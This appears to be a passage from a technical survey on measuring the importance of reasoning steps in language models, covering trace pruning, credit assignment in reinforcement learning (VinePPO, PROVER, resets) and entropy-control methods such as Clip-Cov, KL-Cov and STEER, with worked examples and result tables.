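
### Judged and actual importance

If a reader could tell which steps matter, nobody would need thousands of rollouts. Du and colleagues tested this with language models as the readers. They measured importance as advantage, the change in the probability of reaching the trace's final answer when the model adds a step:

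$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability of the trace's answer before step $a$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its probability after the step. In the worked example above, suppose X is that answer and the model writes the step half the time. Then $V$ is 0.7, $Q$ is 0.9 and the advantage, $Q - V$, is +0.2. Unlike the KL divergence, the advantage is negative when a step makes the answer less likely.

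It is hard to tell which reasoning steps affect the answer just by reading them, as two steps from one geometry solution show. One was about a possible error in the problem setup, and the other was about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first didn't change the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably shifted the answer by more than 10 points and they could attribute the shift to that exact step. For Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8% of steps qualified with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. The rule leaves out gradual changes, so these figures understate how much of a trace influences the answer.

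They then gave judge models the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked how much the step mattered. They scored the rankings by average precision, where random guessing gets about 0.02 and noise in the rollouts limits even a perfect judge to about 0.6. Without fine-tuning, the best judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, reached 0.065. Models fine-tuned on the rollout data reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong final answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with right ones. Mistakes may be easier to spot than good ideas. In wrong responses, the step that matters is also often the sentence that states the final answer, which is easy to identify.

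These models saw only text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the activations of the model that wrote the trace would reveal more. It is evidence against using a language model's rating of a step in place of the step's measured effect. Graders that check whether a step is correct measure something different, since a correct step may have no effect on the outcome.

The results also complicate the ranking in *Thought Anchors*, which placed computation low. In correct responses from the thinking model, uncertainty management and computation were the types most often consequential. Uncertainty management came first on both sets of AIME problems, and computation came first on GSM8K. Du and colleagues worked with whole paragraphs and a smaller model, so the two studies do not contradict each other outright, but computation may not rank low for every model and kind of problem.

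With thinking turned on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it begins. But every rollout from the first step still includes the rest of the reasoning. If a model reliably reached the answer through 300 necessary steps, its chance of success would also start high and stay flat, and each step would have an advantage near zero.

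## Step importance as a guide for pruning traces and assigning credit

Developers who knew which steps of a trace mattered could remove the steps that contribute little before training a small model to imitate long traces. In reinforcement learning, they could give more of the reward to the steps that contribute most. Researchers have tried both, mostly using measures other than counterfactual importance, which compares the final answers a model reaches with and without a step.

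### Pruning the traces a model learns from

Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *EPiC*, wanted to make it cheaper to train ordinary models on R1's traces. They split each trace into steps at its blank lines and kept only the beginning and the end. To keep a fraction $\tau$ of a trace with $n$ steps, the method selects

$$\Omega = \left\{1,\dots,\left\lfloor \tfrac{\tau n}{2} \right\rfloor\right\} \cup \left\{n - \left\lfloor \tfrac{\tau n}{2} \right\rfloor + 1,\dots,n\right\}$$

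With $\tau = 0.5$, a trace of 144 steps loses steps 37 to 108. The idea is that a trace usually begins by working out what the problem asks and ends by settling on an answer, while the middle explores approaches that may lead nowhere. Jia and colleagues also turned full and pruned traces into vectors and estimated their mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. Traces pruned this way shared the most information with the full ones. Mutual information is a proxy for importance, because a step can add little to the vector and still have changed the answer.

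A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 93,000 full traces scored 90.2% on MATH-500. Training on only the first and last quarters of each trace gave comparable accuracy and took over 34% less time. Keeping a random half of the steps still gave 88.0% and took about 40% less time, so choosing the steps well added only about two points. Removing individual tokens was much worse. TokenSkip, which deletes the tokens it scores as least important, produced a weaker model than removing whole steps at random. It tends to delete words such as "wait", and Jia and colleagues suspect that the remaining text no longer shows how one step leads to the next.

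EPiC makes training more efficient, but it isn't designed to shorten the trained model's answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pursued that goal in *STOP*. They had two distilled R1 models solve 1,000 problems, kept the correct traces, and cut each one off at the first step that stated the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the known answer, helped find that step. They then trained each model on its own shortened traces.

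| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained on uncut traces | Trained on traces cut at random | Trained on traces cut at the first correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 87.8%, 3,678 tokens | 87.6%, 2,989 | 81.8%, 1,992 | 86.8%, 2,118 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 87.9%, 3,413 | 82.2%, 3,322 | 74.0%, 1,628 | 87.7%, 2,168 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7%, 10,848 | 53.3%, 9,784 | 23.3%, 8,069 | 46.7%, 7,716 |
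| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 43.3%, 11,855 | 60.0%, 9,948 | 23.3%, 5,170 | 40.0%, 9,555 |

Training on uncut traces raised the Qwen model's AIME score by more than the ten points it gained with pruned traces, so the gain did not come from the pruning. Averaged over both models and three benchmarks (AIME, MATH-500 and GSM8K), training on uncut traces gave 76.1% accuracy and saved 9.9% of tokens, while cutting at the first correct answer gave 72.6% and saved 32.5%. But cutting there clearly beat cutting at random, which suggests that a trace should at least reach a conclusion before it ends. TokenSkip did badly here too, lowering the Qwen model's MATH-500 score to 34.2% and making its answers longer.

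STOP also relies on a proxy. It uses the first correct answer to mark where the text could have ended, much as a stopping probe does, but keeps every step before that point, including false starts. Neither study measured the causal effect of the steps it removed, so they don't show whether pruning by counterfactual importance would work better.

Some pruning methods don't measure how important each step is. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, trained models to write scratch work in one block and its conclusion in the next, then dropped the scratch work from the context while the model was running. This cut the context by 85% on average, but performance on mathematics fell by 8.67%.

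### Why equal credit wastes signal

According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), R1's traces on AIME 2025 average about 23,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about the whole trace. Agents that use tools or browse websites routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in one attempt, also with a single reward at the end.

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the first mistake in failed attempts at hard mathematics problems. More than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th step, so in those attempts GRPO would have penalized at least 50 earlier steps along with the mistake. But at the start of training, over 80% of the groups of attempts contained no correct answer, so every advantage in those groups was zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

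Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its continuations from the point just before a step, and in 70% from the point just after it. The step has raised the chance of success by 0.4, and ideally it would earn that much credit. Suppose also that 30% is the model's success rate on the whole question, and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Under equal credit, the step then earns 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 in a successful trace and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 in a failed one. The average is

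$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times (-0.3) = +0.4$$

So equal credit is right on average, but it penalizes a good step in three traces out of ten. A later sentence that changes nothing also receives +0.7 or −0.3, and this noise cancels out only over many samples.

### Estimating a step's value by resampling

Resampling can measure the +0.4 directly. The model returns to the point $s_t$ just before a step and writes $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, each with a reward $R$ of 1 or 0. It does the same from the point $s_{t+1}$ just after the step, and the difference in success rates is the step's advantage:

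$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

If three of ten continuations from just before a step succeed, and seven of ten from just after it do, the step scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the next step lowers the success rate from 70% to 20%, it scores −0.5, even if the trace ends with the right answer.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues trained models this way in *VinePPO* (2024), the year before *Thought Anchors* appeared. They had found that PPO's value network, which is supposed to predict the reward from each point, ranked alternative steps barely better than chance. So they replaced its predictions with resampled success rates and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. VinePPO beat both PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K. Each round of training usually took longer, but it reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little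 as a third of the time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, which is close to the central observation of *Thought Anchors*. Earlier projects had already used rollouts to label steps for training graders, and a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm had a "Vine" variant that estimated values by restarting from intermediate states. Few environments allow such restarts, but restarting a language model only requires giving it the text up to that point.

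Zhang explains that such a comparison measures a causal effect only if both branches start from the same state and continue under the same conditions, differing just in the step being tested. A rating from a judge model or a learned critic is only a proxy until someone checks it against rollouts like these. Returning to the same state is harder with agents, because rereading the text does not restore a changed file or web page.

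Like *Thought Anchors*, this method requires a lot of compute. Even with only eight continuations per sentence, the model would have to generate the equivalent of about 576 full traces to assign credit within one trace of 144 sentences.

### Choosing where to assign credit

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, avoid resampling altogether. Their method, ACPO, splits a trace at words such as "thus" and "however" where the model was unusually uncertain, and gives each step $S_i$ an attribution score:

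$$C_i = L(S_1,\dots,S_i,Y) - L(S_1,\dots,S_{i-1},Y)$$

Here $L$ is the model's own score for the final answer $Y$ given the steps so far, presumably a log-probability. A step gets more credit if it makes the answer more likely, plus a bonus if the step is important and the model was uncertain when writing it. This credit is a proxy, and like forced answering, it can miss the decision that led to a result.

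In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) resample from only one point per question. The model reads one of its failed attempts and identifies the first wrong step, then writes four new continuations from just before that step. GRPO compares these four with one another and trains the model only on the new text, so the shared beginning gets neither credit nor blame. Four ordinary attempts at the question form a second group.

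According to their theory, if only a fraction $p$ of the points in the model's traces offer a clearly better next step, a perfect detector of such points cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of $1/p^2$, or 100 when $p$ is 0.1. The real detector is far from perfect. In coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the points the detector chose came after the first error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the trace was sound up to the chosen point, and in 16.3% when it already contained the error.

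Yang and colleagues have the model write the correction itself. It compares a failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first mistake and proposes one replacement step, typically under 200 tokens. They tested this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuing from the original mistake succeeded 0.07% of the time, compared with 1.56% from the replacement. Replacements written without a reference solution raised the rate to only 0.17%, so most of the improvement depended on having the solution. Before ordinary GRPO training, the model learned to imitate the correct steps before the mistake and the replacement step, but not the text after it.

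*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents PROVER, a method for agents that combines a judge with rollouts. The judge, a language model, compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference. PROVER then restores the environment to its states before and after those turns and runs eight continuations from each state. If the success rate rose over those turns, PROVER adds the increase to the GRPO advantage of their tokens. In the example above, the bonus would be 0.4.

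A test with only eight continuations is noisy. If the model has a 50% chance of success, a turn that changes nothing will still appear to help about 40% of the time. PROVER ignores apparent decreases, so these errors do not cancel out. Still, the judge seems to find decisions that matter. In a question-answering task, 62.5% of its choices earned a bonus, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen turns.

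### Gains over GRPO and what they cost

| Method | Test | GRPO | With the method | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution scores (Luo and colleagues) | Four mathematics benchmarks, 7B model | 44.8% | 51.4% | No figure given |
| Resets (Samanta and colleagues) | Competition mathematics, 14B model | 25.0% | 25.5% | Roughly the same total |
| Resets (Samanta and colleagues) | StrategyQA, 14B model | 69.5% | 74.9% | Roughly the same total |
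| Self-proposed corrections (Yang and colleagues) | Four mathematics benchmarks, 4B model | 32.0% | 34.9% | About 130,000 continuations to filter corrections, plus fine-tuning |
| Pivotal decisions (Jung and colleagues) | Three agent tasks, 4B model | 60.1% | 64.4% | 2% to 17% more generated tokens, plus the judge |

The attribution method has the largest gain, but it also changes the order and difficulty of the training problems, so its scoring of steps may account for only part of the improvement. Yang and colleagues highlight a gain of nearly 14 points over the untrained model on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. GRPO alone achieves most of that gain, scoring 23.5% against 25.6% for the full method. Their published average includes the training problems, which the table leaves out.

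Resets gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks with the 14-billion-parameter model. But on competition problems of the kind used in training, neither GRPO nor resets beat the untrained model's 26.0%. The biggest gains were in other subjects. The physics score, for example, rose from 26.9% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points between runs. Training on 400 mathematics problems is unlikely to teach much physics, so part of the gain may come from the model getting better at giving answers in the expected form. The coding results are more convincing, because resets reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster.

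The agent experiment has the best controls. GRPO with the same number of extra rollouts scored 59.8%, slightly below ordinary GRPO, so more sampling does not explain PROVER's gain. The judge cost 4 to 11 cents per training step, or about $4 to $11 for a full 100-step run. Each step took 10% longer on household tasks and 62% longer on question answering. However, the reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, so a second training run might give a different gain.

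Resampling from randomly chosen points did not help in either study that tried it. Random resets performed about as well as GRPO, and PROVER with random turns averaged 59.7%. The benefit therefore depends on choosing a good point to resample from. Language models now choose that point by reading the text, although *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found them poor at recognizing consequential steps without special training. Better points might be found using a signal from the activations, but none of these four methods uses one.

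### How much came from interpretability

These training methods owe little to *Thought Anchors*. VinePPO predates it, and Jung and colleagues cite VinePPO as a forerunner but do not cite *Thought Anchors* in their main text. Neither do Samanta and colleagues, who build on their own earlier finding that models can locate their mistakes. Yang and colleagues don't cite it either, and compare their approach to robotics, where a human operator steps in when a learned controller goes wrong. Luo and colleagues draw on information theory and on studies of tokens where the model is uncertain. EPiC came out in June 2025, the same month as *Thought Anchors*, and bases its case for pruning on its own analysis of traces. Reinforcement learning researchers had their own reasons to study which steps matter, and they already had the rollouts to do so.

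*Hiding in Plain Sight* applies *Thought Anchors* directly to make traces less useful for training. Companies that show users their models' reasoning risk having rivals train on it. The paper introduces a defense called TARS, which deletes between 5 and 30 sentences from a finished trace before the user sees it and leaves the final answer unchanged. TARS removes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks. Within each type, it starts with the sentences that receive the most attention through receiver heads, the attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences.

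Some models trained on the edited traces scored lower on mathematics than models trained on the originals, and deleting random sentences lowered scores less. The defense had no effect on MMLU-Pro, or on MATH for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The attention scores are a proxy for importance, and they affect which sentences are deleted less than sentence type does. A simpler defense that removed every sentence containing "wait" or "alternatively" might work nearly as well.

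The defense also makes the reasoning harder for honest users to follow. On MATH, a judge model's rating of the traces fell from 4.62 out of 5 to 4.34 after five deletions and to 2.56 after thirty. TARS removes expressions of doubt and changes of plan first, so anyone reading the trace to check how the model reached its answer would miss them.

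## High-entropy tokens and entropy loss in reinforcement learning

Resampling measures how much a step changes the answer, but every step needs many continuations. Token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, costs almost nothing because the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway. It is a black-box signal, so it's debatable whether methods based on it count as interpretability. If $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the entropy there is

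$$H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v}\ln p_{t,v}$$

Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. If it gives one token 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. Entropy depends on the position, so the same word, such as "thus", can be almost certain in one sentence and one of several plausible options in another.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

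In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on AIME problems. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives and openings, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "suppose" and "assume", while those with the lowest were word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning could go several ways from there.

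One test changed the sampling temperature separately for the forking tokens and the other tokens. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to appear. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it at the forking tokens worked much better than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could turn the text into nonsense.

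Reinforcement learning mostly preserves which token positions have high entropy. After 1,360 steps of training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were also in the base model's most uncertain fifth. Entropy changed more at those positions than elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained on the forking tokens alone. In the GRPO objective, they multiplied each token's term by an indicator that is 1 if its entropy reaches a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise:

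$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\mathbb{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\,\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}_i\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in all the answers, and $\tau$ is set for each batch so that 20% of the tokens pass. In a trace of 4,200 tokens, only about 840 would receive credit. The baseline applied the same training to all tokens, using a variant of GRPO that ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in *DAPO* (2025). The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

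| Base model | Average accuracy, all tokens | Average accuracy, top 20% | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The gain grows with model size, but three models from one family are weak evidence of a trend. The answers also became longer, by 24% for the largest model and 61% for the middle one, so some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the largest model gained the most accuracy with the smallest increase in length. The method doesn't reduce training compute much, because the model still has to generate every token.

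When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens, accuracy fell well below that of ordinary training. Part of the reason is that the update for a sampled token is proportional to $(1-p)\hat{A}$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\hat{A}$ is its estimated advantage, as Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) derive in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. For the same advantage, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets an update 50 times larger than one with a probability of 0.99. Ordinary training therefore already learns little from most low-entropy tokens, and dropping them should do little harm.

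That doesn't explain why dropping them helps the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it helps the model explore. Overall entropy stayed higher for most of training when the model learned from the top 20% of tokens than when it learned from the top 10%, the top 50% or all of them, so it presumably tried a wider range of approaches. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was similar with 10%, 20% and 50%.

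The advantage also carried over from mathematics training to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The only test outside the Qwen family used Llama-3.1-8B, which solved about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B. Training on forking tokens still did better, but both versions scored so low on AIME that the researchers find the result less convincing.

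### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapse happens when a model becomes nearly certain of every token early in training. Its answers to a question are then almost the same, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed entropy falling during training in 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, with two thirds of the training left, the models had made over 93% of their gains.

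Accuracy $R$ and average entropy $H$ followed a simple curve in these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, they did not depend on which of three training algorithms was used. With made-up values of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy would be 43.5% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48.9% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. Accuracy can't exceed $b - a$, because entropy can't fall below zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

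Cui and colleagues conclude that the model trades entropy for reward, and that running out of entropy limits its performance. Their formula's close fit doesn't establish this, because in most training runs accuracy rises quickly and entropy falls quickly before both level off, so a smooth curve will connect them whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues also restrict the formula to training without entropy control, and note that studies with other models or data have found different patterns.

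### Which updates lower entropy

The last layer of a model gives every possible token a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Building on earlier work, Cui and colleagues show that a small change in the logits changes the entropy at that position by about minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its logit. In one kind of update, called natural policy gradient, each logit moves in proportion to the token's advantage $A$, which gives

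$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\ln\pi(a),\,A(a)\right)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For the ordinary policy gradient, $\pi(a)A(a)$ takes the place of $A(a)$.

For the three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising the logit of the first by 0.1 should lower the entropy by about 0.017 nats (0.018 by exact calculation). Raising the logit of the third by 0.1 should increase the entropy by about 0.012 nats (0.011 by exact calculation). The effect changes sign at a probability of $e^{-H}$, here 0.36. Rewarding a token above this probability concentrates the distribution, and rewarding one below it spreads the distribution out. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect, so penalizing an already unlikely token also lowers the entropy.

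In a training run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive and rose and fell with the rate of entropy loss. It was higher for easy questions. This makes sense because the model's most likely answers to them tend to be right, and training makes those answers even more likely.

The formula is less accurate for individual tokens. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared its estimates with measured changes in entropy during the training of three Qwen models and found correlations of 0.05 or less. Their own estimate, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, reached correlations of about 0.4. The covariance therefore seems to explain well why entropy falls on average, though it seems to predict the effect of a particular update poorly.

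### Three ways to keep entropy up

The traditional remedy for falling entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. Cui and colleagues tried bonuses of several sizes. Small bonuses had little effect, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate one kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a bonus does harm because it also adds uncertainty in the middle of words and formulas, where usually only one continuation is right.

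Clip-Higher, one of the four techniques in *DAPO*, changes the clipping rule. With the usual limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% per update. A token at 0.01 can then reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is never affected by the limit because a 20% increase would take it to 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The rare token can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, and this difference compounds over successive updates. If every batch pushed the token to its limit, getting from 1% to 50% would take 22 batches with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

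Raising the lower limit as well would counteract this, because training could then reduce the probability of rare tokens further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed the effect of both limits by removing them one at a time. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced, use the covariance itself to choose tokens. Each token $y_i$ in a batch gets the score

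$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i) = \left(\ln\pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln\pi}\right)\left(A(y_i) - \overline{A}\right)$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those that score between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. In a batch of a million tokens, it drops about 200. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, between 0.02% and 0.2% of the batch, and adds a penalty for moving away from the probabilities the model had when it wrote the answers.

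If the following figures are typical, Clip-Cov preserves entropy mainly by stopping training from making rare tokens in wrong answers even rarer, rather than by restraining overconfidence in correct ones. A log-probability can't be greater than zero, so a likely token's log-probability can exceed the batch average by no more than the model's average entropy. For the similar model that Jin and colleagues trained, this was about 0.37 nats at the start of training. With eight answers per question, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, so a likely token in a correct answer scores just under 1 at best, and Clip-Cov would ignore it. A token with a probability of 1% in a failed answer with an advantage of −0.58 scores about 2.5.

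Cui and colleagues report that after entropy levelled off under ordinary GRPO, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times as high. With Qwen2.5-32B, KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%, and on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 36.8%. Clip-Cov averaged 50.3% and Clip-Higher 47.2%. The documentation of the training library verl, *Recipe* (2025), includes a ready-made script for the method.

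In *DAPO*, the full set of techniques raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Clip-Higher, the second technique added, contributed only two of those 20 percentage points. The largest gain, eight points, came from the last technique added, which replaces questions where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

### Whether higher entropy means better reasoning

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy by holding entropy near its starting level while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO. So a model can improve without losing entropy, and the curve from Cui and colleagues describes only what happens by default.

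But keeping entropy high did not help much either. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the model with the bonus scored 45.4% with a final entropy of 0.31 nats, and the GRPO model scored 45.0% with a final entropy of 0.018 nats. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and accuracy during training ranged from +0.63 for instruction following to −0.89 for programming, and was weak for most of the mathematics benchmarks. Cui and colleagues likewise found no relationship between the level of entropy they set and performance.

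Other groups have since run the same methods, with mixed results. The table gives the change in average accuracy compared with GRPO, in percentage points. The benchmarks differ somewhat between studies.

| Study and model | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Forking tokens only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.0 | not tested |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | +1.4 | +4.5 | +6.4 | not tested |
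| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | not tested |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | not reported | −1.7 | not reported | not reported |

The large gains all come from the 32-billion-parameter model, and neither replication used a model that size. Perhaps only large models benefit much, as both Cui and colleagues and Wang and colleagues suggest, or perhaps the original gains were partly due to luck or tuning. A 32-billion-parameter replication by another group would help more to distinguish these explanations than further tests at 7 billion.

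The benefit is clearer when the model gets many attempts. Jin and colleagues also counted how often at least one of 64 answers was correct. GRPO reached 71.3% and Clip-Cov 75.8%, despite their nearly identical average accuracy. This fits the idea that entropy keeps a model's attempts varied. The benefit matters most to developers who can check the answers or plan to train the model further.

Some of that benefit may not require covariance. Jin and colleagues randomly dropped a small share of tokens with positive advantages from the update. Average accuracy was 44.9%, against 45.0% for Clip-Cov, although Clip-Cov was 2.7 points better over 64 attempts. They attribute the entropy collapse to the fact that sampled tokens tend to be likely ones, so rewarding them narrows the distribution. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.88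 nats when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern.

### Methods that miss their target

Several methods keep all the tokens but give extra credit to uncertain ones, in the hope of encouraging exploration. Hao and colleagues found that two of them, an entropy-based advantage and a method called GTPO, can make entropy fall faster. Entropy changes most at high-entropy positions, so extra credit there speeds up any rise or fall already under way.

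Jin and colleagues also saw entropy fall further with the entropy-based advantage than with GRPO, yet its average accuracy was 45.5%, the second highest of the methods they tested. Since a method can fail at its stated purpose of controlling entropy and still work, it is hard to credit entropy control for the gains of the methods that achieve it.

The solution from Hao and colleagues, STEER, estimates how much an update will change the entropy at each position and reduces the weight of tokens with large estimated changes in either direction:

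$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max|\Omega|}\right)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the estimated change and the maximum is over the batch. The researchers set $\alpha$ to keep every weight at or above 0.7, so even the most disruptive token keeps most of its influence. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER averaged 48.6% across six mathematics benchmarks and two training runs, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 45.7% for Clip-Cov. It also beat GRPO on three programming tests, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. When the researchers loosened the clipping limits until clipping almost never happened, STEER still scored 48.5% and entropy stayed steady, while Clip-Cov could not reliably control entropy.

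Training with Clip-Cov can fail outright. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH-500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers ran up to the token limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt fails, GRPO has no signal to bring the model back, and Clip-Cov had few tokens to act on in that state. This was one run, and it doesn't show that Clip-Cov caused the failure.

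The same study found no stable ranking of methods. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3 billion parameters and KL-Cov had the best at 7 billion, but DAPO was the best 7-billion-parameter method on MATH-500 with a single attempt. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, about six points below DAPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of many training runs, reports that low entropy was sometimes a sign of productive learning, and that entropy could stay high while accuracy fluctuated. It advises reading entropy alongside validation accuracy.

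An average can also hide where the uncertainty lies. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) divides the vocabulary into two groups and proves that the change in entropy splits exactly into changes within each group and a change in the balance between them. Total entropy could therefore fall because a model becomes more certain about how to phrase its reasoning, even if it remains uncertain about which approach to take.

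One fairly consistent drawback of very low entropy is overconfidence. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO training, their model gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two had narrowed. The effect was stronger in runs where entropy fell further. This overconfidence may partly explain why DEER, which stops reasoning when the model's output confidence is high, sometimes stops too soon.

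### Signal in the confident text

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, object that the confident, low-entropy passages between forks also distinguish good answers from bad ones. They compared several answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the same question and found some of these passages only in correct answers, some only in wrong ones, and some in both. One passage found only in wrong answers was a repeated multiplication of 212/392 by 2,520. A mention of the Pythagorean theorem appeared in both kinds of answer, so it did little to predict whether the model would succeed.

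Across mathematics benchmarks, the overlap of low-entropy passages between correct answers correlated strongly with accuracy ($r = 0.94$). This is limited evidence that the passages improve accuracy, because easy problems have short, standard solutions, which would raise both accuracy and overlap anyway. Accuracy and overlap also rose together during training, but a model that loses entropy will repeat itself more regardless of whether the passages help.

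Their training method, LESS, changes the advantage of each low-entropy passage according to where else it occurs in the group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with advantages of +1.73, and six are wrong, with −0.58:

| Passage | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under LESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In both correct answers and no wrong one | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| In one correct answer and no wrong one | +1.73 | +0.87 |
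| In correct and wrong answers | +1.73 or −0.58 | 0 |
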